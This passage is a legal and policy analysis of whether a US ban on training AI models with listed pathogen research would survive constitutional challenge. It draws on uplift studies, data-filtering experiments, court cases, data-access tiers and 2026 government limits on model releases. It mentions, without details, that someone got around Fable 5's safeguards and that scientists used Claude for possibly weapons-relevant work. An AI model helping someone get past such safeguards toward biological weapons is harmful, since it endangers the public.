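Some of the government's best evidence would come from AI developers. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model had reached CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In the card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement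 much less clear than for previous models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

If a company sued over the ban, the government would quote the company's own system card against it. But the card reports a judgement rather than a measurement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, highlights how much the CB-2 conclusion depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. A court would want to know who did that work and how they reached their scores.

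The most careful experiment suggests the opposite, at least for older models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological safety filters switched off.

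Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

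Under *Brown*, the trial would be very strong evidence for a developer. But the models in it are now well over a year old, and later work suggests that they failed for reasons that no longer hold. For the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat logs and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the roughly 21% implied by the original count. Bad advice from the models caused some of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues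 found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Other evidence concerns planning. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written biology questions and 47 people with scientific training on programming tasks. Neither group did laboratory work. The developer would argue that someone with a good plan is still far from producing a virus, and the 2025 trial supports that. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns that this offers limited reassurance, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

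Some evidence also comes from real users. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported work on biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) that the company blocked them. These cases, which are behind the safeguard failures mentioned in the first section, make the danger harder to dismiss as speculation. But the users were trained scientists who could have read any listed paper themselves.

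This evidence is probably enough to show what the Court in *Brown* called an "actual problem", but it is much weaker at connecting that problem to the listed research. Novices in the trial struggled with growing cells and assembling DNA, which are covered in ordinary textbooks and manuals that the statute doesn't restrict. Anthropic's CB-1 finding also concerns known weapons. Papers on how a mutation changes a virus's spread matter most to someone designing a new virus, which Anthropic thinks its model still can't do. The government's evidence is therefore strongest for a danger that the ban would do little to reduce.

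### What happens when developers leave data out

To show that the ban would work, the government would cite experiments on data filtering, such as the ESM3 and Evo 2 results from the first section. Both biological models did worse on viral tasks after their developers withheld viral data. Evo 2's developers tested whether it could predict how well a virus with a given mutation would still function. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this evidence as early.

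The third experiment concerns text, so its models are closer to chatbots. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained a series of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some were trained on all the text. For the others, one program flagged documents containing terms connected with biological threats, and a second decided which of those to remove. The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. It also held up better against later tampering than safeguards added to a finished model.

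*Deep Ignorance* helps the government's case. It shows that withholding text from training can remove knowledge from a language model, and that doing so need not cost the developer much or make the model worse at other things. But later training, or documents that a user supplies, can restore some of what was withheld.

However, none of the three experiments tested the sample statute. The ESM3 and Evo 2 developers removed huge numbers of sequences, which the agency could not list because a sequence alone doesn't link a genetic change to anything. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed any document that looked dangerous, whether it was a journal article or a web page. The statute would remove a listed article but leave any textbook chapter, news report or forum post that repeats its findings, unless the agency listed those too.

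To prove its case directly, the government would need to compare how much two large models could help someone make a virus more dangerous, when the models differed only in whether they had trained on listed research. No one appears to have published such a comparison. Training two large models is expensive, but Congress could fund a comparison of smaller ones before it passed the law. Judges would expect some effort of that kind, because the *Deep Ignorance* team did it with a research budget.

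There are reasons to expect a positive result for datasets. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in a report on AI and biology that the available data largely determine what biological models can do. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. No comparable dataset exists for dangerous traits in viruses. Public databases hold millions of viral sequences, but few come with measurements of how infectious the virus is or how well it evades immunity, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises the report. The National Academies concluded that this shortage is largely why current models cannot design new pathogens.

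Both sides could use that finding. It supports the government's claim that building a dangerous model requires data linking genes to traits. It also implies that most of those data have not been collected, let alone published, so a ban on training on published research would address only a small part of the problem. The National Academies themselves advised monitoring new datasets and opposed broad restrictions on data.

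Models may also learn to infer what the listed papers report, since some can already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. OpenAI has begun to measure a related ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model sees the background to an experiment and estimates whether the result will support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model could not have read the answers. If models get good at this, withholding published results will achieve less each year, and a ban that a court upheld on today's evidence might not survive a second challenge.

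### Everyone the ban leaves free

A law is underinclusive if it leaves alone much of the conduct that causes the harm it targets. In *Brown* the Court called California's law "wildly underinclusive" because it restricted games but not cartoons or pictures of guns. The Court treated that alone as enough to defeat the law. The law also let a child have the games if one parent, or an aunt or uncle, agreed. The Court saw these gaps as a sign that the state might dislike game makers.

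The sample statute has large gaps of the same sort. Anyone may read listed papers, including the people most able to misuse them. Foreign developers may train on them abroad and publish the weights for Americans to download. A chatbot may look up a listed paper and explain it to a user. The statute also covers only models above a set size, but the best evidence on the effects of data comes from biological models, which can be fairly small. The openly released version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading chatbot. If Congress set the threshold with chatbots in mind, the statute would miss the models that the experiments suggest are a concern.

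If the agency published its list of the papers that officials consider most dangerous, it would create a gap in the ban's protection by showing anyone who means harm which papers to read. The government could keep the list secret, but then developers could not know what to leave out of their training data.

The government would reply by citing the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015). Lanell Williams-Yulee, a lawyer in Tampa, ran for a county judgeship and signed a letter asking voters for contributions of up to $500. Florida lets a judicial candidate's campaign committee ask for money but forbids the candidate to ask personally. The state bar disciplined her, and she argued that the rule was pointless because the committee could ask the same people and the candidate could then write them thank-you notes.

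The Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the rule, five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state need not address every part of a problem at once and may focus on its most pressing concerns. A gap counts against a law when the law leaves out conduct that harms the state's interest "in a comparable way". Roberts thought a personal request from a candidate for judge put more pressure on a lawyer than a letter from a committee. He also wrote that narrow tailoring does not require a law to be "perfectly tailored".

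On that reasoning, the government may distinguish a model from a human reader. A virologist reads a few hundred papers a year and answers to an employer, while a model can draw on thousands and advise anyone who asks, whatever their purpose. This fairly answers the objection that people may still read the papers. The same reasoning helps with the objection about foreign developers, because Congress can't easily regulate them and need not wait until it can. Bloomfield and colleagues say their own data controls will work in the long run only if other countries with major biology laboratories adopt similar ones, but they don't treat that as a reason to wait.

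The answer fails for a chatbot that looks papers up, because it can also serve anyone at any hour and compare papers. The government would have to show that training on the papers adds something that searching them does not. This is plausible for biological models, because they find patterns across a whole dataset. For chatbots, the government would need evidence that nobody seems to have gathered.

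*Williams-Yulee* may also be unusual. The interest there was public confidence in judges, which Roberts said does not lend itself to documentary proof. The effect of training data does lend itself to such proof. *Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017) counts the case as only the third time the Court had upheld a law under strict scrutiny in a free speech case. Many commentators thought the majority had weakened the test. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, called the rule "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag". Roberts did cite *Holder* as an earlier case in which a law survived strict scrutiny, which helps the government argue that the test can be met.

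### The research it would stop

The ban would also be overinclusive, meaning that it would stop much harmless or useful work. Existing vaccines may fail against a virus that escapes immunity, so vaccine designers want to know which mutations let it escape. Public health agencies want to know too, so they can pick out a worrying variant from the thousands of sequences that laboratories submit during an outbreak. The fine-tuning made Evo 2 better at predicting immune escape, an ability that both an attacker and a vaccine laboratory would want.

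This makes the overlap hard to remove by redrafting. California could have narrowed its law by covering fewer games, but if Congress lists fewer viruses, the dangerous papers and the useful papers on each remaining virus are still largely the same. The flat version has no exception for a laboratory with good security, and neither version has one for an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly is so valuable then. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on a related version of their proposal, describes a genuine tension between tiered access and the pressure to share data in an outbreak. Under the sample statute, a laboratory would have to wait during an outbreak for the agency to take papers off the list.

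The government could point out that vaccine researchers worked without large models for most of the field's history, and that a ban would still let them read the papers and train small models on them. That argument would be somewhat persuasive if the size threshold for the ban were high. But the lower Congress sets the threshold to catch dangerous biological models, the more vaccine research it stops, and if Congress raises the threshold to protect that research, the ban will miss the dangerous models.

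*Williams-Yulee* helps the government less here. Roberts emphasised that Florida had restricted a "narrow slice" of speech, since a candidate could still say anything to anyone except "Please give me money". A ban on one kind of computation is similarly narrow for a chatbot company, which can train on nearly everything else, but it covers all the important work of a laboratory whose whole project is to predict immune escape.

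### Vagueness in the list

A law is invalid if people can't tell what it forbids, even if its purpose is good. This rule comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. It is meant to give people fair warning and stop officials from enforcing a law as they please, and judges apply it more strictly when a law affects speech. In *Brown*, Justice Alito and Chief Justice Roberts voted against California for this reason. One of the law's tests was whether a game appealed to "a deviant or morbid interest of minors", and Alito thought the law's terms lacked the precision the Constitution demands. In *Holder*, by contrast, the majority found that the terrorism law gave adequate notice of what it prohibited.

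A published list removes much of the difficulty, because a developer can search its data for the titles. But the meaning of "train on" is still unclear. A listed paper may also exist as an early draft, a translation, a conference talk or a table in somebody else's database. A review article may summarise it in two sentences, and a newspaper may quote one of them. A developer who trains on a large part of the internet can't avoid every trace of a well-known finding, and the statute does not define which traces count.

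The terrorism law in *Holder* applied only to people who acted knowingly, and the sample statute has no such requirement. Congress could add one, identify each listed item by its exact text, and give developers time to comply when the agency adds a paper in the middle of a training run. Those changes would probably satisfy a court on vagueness. They would also make the ban less effective, since a developer could lawfully train a model on the review article that reports the same finding.

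The agency's instructions are vaguer than the list. Almost any paper on the genetics of an infectious disease links genes in some way to how the pathogen spreads, so officials could list a great many papers or very few. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise similar vagueness in existing federal policy, under which scientists judge whether an experiment can be "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. They consider that test too uncertain for non-experts to apply. Their proposed tiers use the same phrase, for data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties of viruses, but they want an expert board to turn the tiers into clear rules that name the viral families, types of data and quantities covered. If Congress put rules like those into the sample statute, a developer would find it much harder to argue that officials were choosing papers at will.

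### Both tests applied to two lists

Much depends on whether the agency's list is narrow or broad. A narrow list would cover papers and datasets showing that particular changes make a virus spread better or evade immunity more, and only for the few virus families likely to cause a human pandemic. A broad list would cover every published result linking a pathogen's genes to its spread or to immunity, including pathogens of livestock and crops.

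Under strict scrutiny, the broad list would almost certainly fail. The government could not explain why preventing a human pandemic requires it to keep models from learning about wheat rust, and the harm to ordinary research would be enormous. The narrow list has a better chance because it targets the most worrying findings and leaves nearly all of biology alone, but it would probably still fail on present evidence. No experiment shows how much a large model would lose without those papers, and under *Brown* the government bears the risk of that uncertainty. The laboratory could also point out that Congress made no exceptions for secure facilities or outbreaks. Even with good evidence on all these points, the ban would fail if a less restrictive rule, such as a control on new data or on finished models, would work as well.

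Congress could reduce the burden on research by narrowing the list, but the ban would then be less like the experiments, which all removed large amounts of material. A broader list would be closer to what the researchers tested but much harder to defend as necessary.

Intermediate scrutiny would ease the government's task by not requiring the least restrictive option and by letting the government rely on predictions. The *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Supreme Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, so a judge could uphold the law without agreeing with Congress's prediction. The Court upheld it in 1997, five to four, after examining a record that included years of congressional hearings. In *TikTok* the justices gave similar weight to Congress's fears about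 what China might do.

With a similar record, the narrow list could well survive. Congress could hear from the researchers behind Evo 2 and *Deep Ignorance*, put the system cards in evidence, and infer that what holds for large collections of data also holds, to a lesser degree, for their most dangerous part. That inference is reasonable though unproven. The government would still have to show that the harm is real and that the ban would directly reduce it, as Judge Martin required in *Junger*. It would also have to explain why a chatbot may search for papers it may not be trained on. The broad list would probably fail even this test, because it would burden substantially more research than the danger requires.

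A statute limited to datasets would be the government's safest choice. A court is more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on datasets than to restrictions on papers, and the experiments on biological models are more directly relevant to datasets. If the sample statute were challenged as written, the government could ask the court to strike out the word "papers" and leave the rest in force.

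| List and test | Likely result | Fact on which the result depends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list, strict scrutiny | Probably fails | Whether an experiment shows that a large model without these papers is much less able to help make a virus more dangerous |
| Broad list, strict scrutiny | Almost certainly fails | How much vaccine, surveillance and farm research trains large models on the listed work |
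| Narrow list, intermediate scrutiny | Could survive with a good record in Congress | Whether training on the papers adds a danger that letting a model search them does not |
| Broad list, intermediate scrutiny | Probably fails | Whether the agency could drop most of the list without making dangerous models more likely |

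## Controls on research data before it is published

The sample statute applies only after a paper is published and anyone can copy it. Congress could instead control dangerous data before publication. Judges distrust prior restraints more than later penalties, so acting early doesn't by itself make a restriction easier to defend. But the government often has more latitude to restrict information before publication, because it owns the data, employs the scientist, pays for the experiment or is the customer for the finished model. Without such a connection, a control on unpublished data may be harder to defend than a ban on training.

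### Classification and Directive 189

Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, and show it only to people with clearance. *Houchins*, a case about press access to a jail, suggests that outsiders have no constitutional right to see it. A federal laboratory could therefore keep its measurements of a virus secret, and no outside developer could train on them. Officials generally can't classify what a private scientist discovers with private money, except in fields such as nuclear weapons, where the Atomic Energy Act makes design information secret from the moment it is created.

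Much American virology falls between these cases, because universities do it with federal money. National Security Decision Directive 189, the Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set the rule for such work. Officials worried that Soviet-bloc intelligence services were collecting research from American universities. A 1982 study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, had found that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but little of it through open university science.

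The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research here means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. To control such results for national security, an agency must classify them, and it must consider doing so before it awards the grant. It may not restrict how scientists report unclassified results "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

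The Defense Department reaffirmed this policy in 2010, according to FAS, a group that follows government secrecy. But because it is only a presidential policy, a president could withdraw it, and Congress could override it by statute. Until then, a health agency that wanted its grantees to keep unclassified viral data in a secure database would need to cite a statute allowing it.

### Promises of secrecy

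The government has the most control over people who have promised to keep its secrets. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and agreed not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without asking. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the US Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, and awarded the government his profits from the book. He had already received about $60,000. The majority reasoned that he had broken a trust by denying the agency a chance to check the manuscript. It added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without a signed agreement.

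*Snepp* would support a similar promise from a scientist who works with classified pathogen data, or from a contractor who trains a model on it. The case is weak support for restricting a university virologist who has never seen a government secret, because the majority stressed that few government jobs involve as much trust as a CIA agent's. A government legal opinion in the Knight Institute's *Constitutionality of Regulations Requiring Prepublication Clearance of Books by Former Iranian Hostages* concluded that courts would often refuse to enforce another agency's broad clearance rules. Even the CIA would have had to seek an injunction if Snepp had submitted his book and refused to remove a passage.

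### Conditions on grants

Most virologists have made no such promise, but many depend on federal grants. The leading case on what the government may ask in return is *Rust v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. The Court upheld, five to four, federal rules that barred staff in government-funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion as a method of family planning. It reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for another, and that an organisation could still advocate abortion through a separate project with its own money.

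The US Supreme Court limited that power in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because they worked with prostitutes. The Court ruled for them, six to two, holding that the government may specify what its money is for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the programme. The required policy did control this, because a group can't profess a belief in its funded work and disclaim it elsewhere.

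Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", since officials can always describe a programme so that it includes the condition they want. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the line made little sense because a grant for one activity frees a group's other funds for activities that undermine the programme.

Under these cases, the government could probably require a laboratory to securely store any data it produces with a federal grant. The laboratory could still run another experiment with private money and publish the results. A condition covering everything the laboratory learns about viruses, regardless of who paid for the research, would probably be invalid.

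The law is less clear on whether the government may require approval before scientists publish the work it funds. The closest decision is the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had offered Stanford about $1.5 million for work on an artificial heart. The proposed contract would have required researchers to give forty-five days' notice before publishing preliminary findings and allowed a contracting officer to block publication. Stanford objected, and NIH gave the contract to another university.

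Judge Harold Greene called the clause a prior restraint and ordered NIH to award Stanford the contract without it. He distinguished *Rust* because Stanford's researchers could not discuss the project's findings even on their own time. He also relied on a passage in *Rust* that gives universities extra protection against vague or overbroad conditions. The officer could block findings that "could create erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health", and Greene asked how anyone would know what that covered.

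His point about the researchers' own time is open to question, because the government was paying for the work that produced the findings, and a judge applying *Alliance* might treat them as part of the programme. His objection to vagueness is stronger, but careful drafting could resolve it. Williams, writing about research that people could misuse, likewise argues that the government can carefully define what it funds instead of banning or classifying the work.

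### The government as a customer

The government also buys AI systems and can set conditions on what it buys. An agency choosing a chatbot for its staff could require a model that was not trained on listed research. A developer that objected could decline the sale or offer the agency a separate model. In July 2025 President Trump used the same power for a different purpose, ordering agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

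The agency would have a weaker case if it refused to buy from any company that had ever trained any model on listed research, because it would be using its purchases to control products it wasn't buying. *Alliance* concerned grants, but its reasoning would count against such a term. Even Scalia wrote that the government could not bar companies from defence contracts for refusing to condemn prostitution, because that has nothing to do with defence. The agency would have a better argument than the government would in Scalia's example, because a developer's training data has more to do with the quality and safety of what it sells.

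The Supreme Court also protected existing contractors from retaliation in 1996, when it held that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish haulier's contract because he had criticised county officials. A developer that lost its federal business after publicly opposing the list would have a similar claim. Purchasing terms would do little about the danger anyway, because companies that don't sell to the government could ignore them.

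### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 American officials found they could do little once scientists had finished a paper. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. With NIH funding, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. NIH did not know that the results could be dangerous until it saw the manuscripts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

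The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, reviewed both papers that autumn. It recommended publishing the general conclusions but withholding the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the government to set up a secure way to share those details with scientists who needed them. The health department asked the authors and journals to follow these recommendations. It could not require them to, because it had no authority over publishers and the work was not classified. Such requests do not violate the First Amendment unless officials back them with threats.

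Both journals delayed publication. In February 2012 a World Health Organization panel concluded that the benefits of publishing the papers in full outweighed the risks, and recommended doing so. It also saw legal obstacles to a restricted system, because countries that supply flu samples expect to share in what scientists learn from them. On 30 March the American board reversed itself, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). It backed a revised version of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and a revised version of Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The members had seen new information, some of it in a classified briefing. Both papers appeared, and *Nature*'s editors decided not to consider withholding key details from any paper in future.

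The Dutch government used a stronger tool, telling Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He first said he would submit the paper anyway, then applied for the licence and got it. His employer challenged the requirement in court. European rules exempt basic research, and the two sides disagreed about whether his experiments qualified. A trial court ruled for the government in 2013. Two years later an appeals court annulled that ruling because Fouchier already had his licence, without deciding whether his experiments were exempt.

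American export rules could unintentionally have a similar effect. They also exempt fundamental research, but the Congressional Research Service explained in its account of the affair that work loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A grant condition that only let officials read a paper first might therefore require the laboratory to get a licence before sharing its results with a foreign colleague, even one working in the United States.

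The White House responded in March 2012 by telling agencies to look for such risks in the research they fund, including at the proposal stage. NIH checked 785 projects involving the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and found ten that raised concern, seven of them on influenza.

### Five levels of data

The Biosecurity Data Level proposal would also move the decision to before scientists collect the data. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels according to what a model could learn from it.

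| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, for example from genome sequences | People with managed access, such as a registered account |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | People whose identity someone has accredited |
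| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | People with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity more than known natural strains | People or projects that pass "pre-screening", a term the proposal does not define |

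Most of the research listed in the sample statute would fall into the top two levels. At those levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their code on the data instead of downloading it. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. Staff would check results before letting them out of the system, and nobody could take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. At lower levels, the safeguards would include access logs and software that detects unusual downloads.

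Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University and one of the proposal's lead authors, guessed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that about 99% of biological data would stay fully open. She thought the top levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer. She had no count to rely on and noted that outsiders know much less about private research than about government-funded work. The ten projects NIH identified fit her guess, though NIH used different criteria and counted only its own research.

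The proposal covers new data because nobody can recall a dataset that people have already copied. Data on what mutations do is also expensive to produce because it requires a specialised laboratory, while biological models are getting cheaper to build. Bloomfield told Fordham Now that regulating the models would therefore be difficult. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results suggest that withholding data can work, and the National Academies found that most of the data a dangerous model would need does not exist yet. A rule on new data also lets readers and developers keep the lawful copies they already have, so it avoids much of the objection to the sample statute.

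### Rules for grantees and rules for everyone

In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (2026), Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield discuss enforcing the levels through either conditions on NIH grants or a mandatory federal regime. They prefer the mandatory regime because much pathogen research happens without federal money. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with power over all scientists. NIH would act first only if Congress was slow.

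Grant conditions would be easier to defend under the First Amendment. A rule requiring data from a funded experiment to go into a secure system defines what the government is buying, as in *Rust*, and a precise list of virus families and data types would address Greene's complaint about vagueness. But to act alone, NIH would need a statute that satisfied Directive 189. It could cite its general power to set contract terms, which Greene accepted as authority for the clause in Stanford's contract. That power is a weak basis for a national system of data controls, and a president who wanted such a system would do better to amend the directive.

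The mandatory regime would close the gap in coverage but lose the legal advantage. Suppose a vaccine company pays for its own experiments, measures how hundreds of mutations help a virus evade immunity, and wants to post the table online. If the data fell in the top level, reviewers would decide what could leave the secure system. The company has taken no grant, signed no secrecy agreement and seen no government secret, yet officials would be stopping it from publishing truthful information because of the subject. If the First Amendment covers the table, that is a content-based prior restraint. In the Stanford case, the government's lawyers conceded that they could not impose NIH's approval clause on scientists who took no public money.

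In this respect the mandatory regime is harder to defend than the sample statute, which lets the company publish whatever it likes. A developer challenging the statute has to persuade a judge that training is speech or closely tied to it, while a company challenging the mandatory regime only has to show that scientists are communicating when they post results for other scientists.

The government would still have some arguments. It could compare a table of measurements to the aeronautical chart in the Third Circuit's example, though under *Sorrell* even pharmacy records may be speech. It could narrow the restraint, but not remove it, by letting the company publish its conclusions and withholding only the full table, much as the advisory board first suggested for the bird-flu papers. The *Progressive* ruling would also help the government more here than with published papers, because the table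 would not yet be public, but that ruling concerned hydrogen bombs and was vacated.

If "pre-screening" means only that staff check the people who ask to use data in a government repository, it raises little constitutional difficulty, because the government may choose whom it lets in. A serious problem arises when a law forces private scientists to put their results there and bars them from publishing elsewhere. The lower levels raise a milder version of this problem, since a law that made private scientists collect names before sharing viral sequences would deter some readers, as the reply cards did in *Lamont*.

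### Outbreaks, deadlines and appeals

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a writer who otherwise admires the proposal, applies it to the research that began in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

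*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a version of the proposal published in *Science*, would let expert panels lift restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the COVID-19 virus would spread, and a panel would have had to decide before it had good evidence. According to the blog post, the exception must therefore work quickly and not depend on a committee's deliberations. Congress could write it to take effect automatically when health officials report a cluster of cases caused by a new virus. This might release dangerous data after a false alarm, but waiting for a panel to decide could delay a vaccine.

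An exception limited to the virus causing the outbreak might also be too narrow. Pannu pointed out in her interview that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of research on the original SARS virus. The proposal would have restricted some of that research when scientists did it, and such an exception would not have covered it because it concerned a different virus. Qualified scientists could still have used it in a secure system, but only if they already had access or could get it within days.

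Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and that scientists often have no practical way to appeal. In their proposed system, scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. They do not specify how many days each step should take.

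These provisions would also help in court, because officials who must decide quickly and answer to someone independent have less room to censor. They don't fully meet the *Freedman* rules, though, because Bloomfield and his co-authors leave the scientist to appeal. For scientists who take no federal money, Congress would probably have to require the Board to seek a court order each time it wanted to stop a publication.

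## Rules on release, access, use and disclosure

Controls on new data don't affect research already in print. Congress could let developers train on those papers and regulate what happens afterward. A deployment rule governs how a developer releases a finished model, who may use it and for what. Congress could also require DNA sellers to screen their orders, or require developers only to disclose their training data. Most of these rules carry less First Amendment risk than the sample statute because they don't depend on the subject of a published paper. But several stop working once anyone can download the model.

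### Government control of model releases in 2026

The federal government began to control releases of AI models in June 2026 without a new statute. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

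A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which it presented as a version of its new Mythos 5 that was safe for general use. Reason reported that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 itself only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

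In the letter, officials did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

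The order's legal basis was shaky for reasons unrelated to speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a power to tell one company, confidentially, that it needs a licence. The regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. It is also doubtful that answering someone's question exports anything. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but a Fable user sees the model's answers, not its weights. The department could reply that a rival can partly copy a model by training on its answers to a huge number of questions. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

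Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About twenty companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. It also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Engadget's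 *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The administration allowed a broad launch in July.

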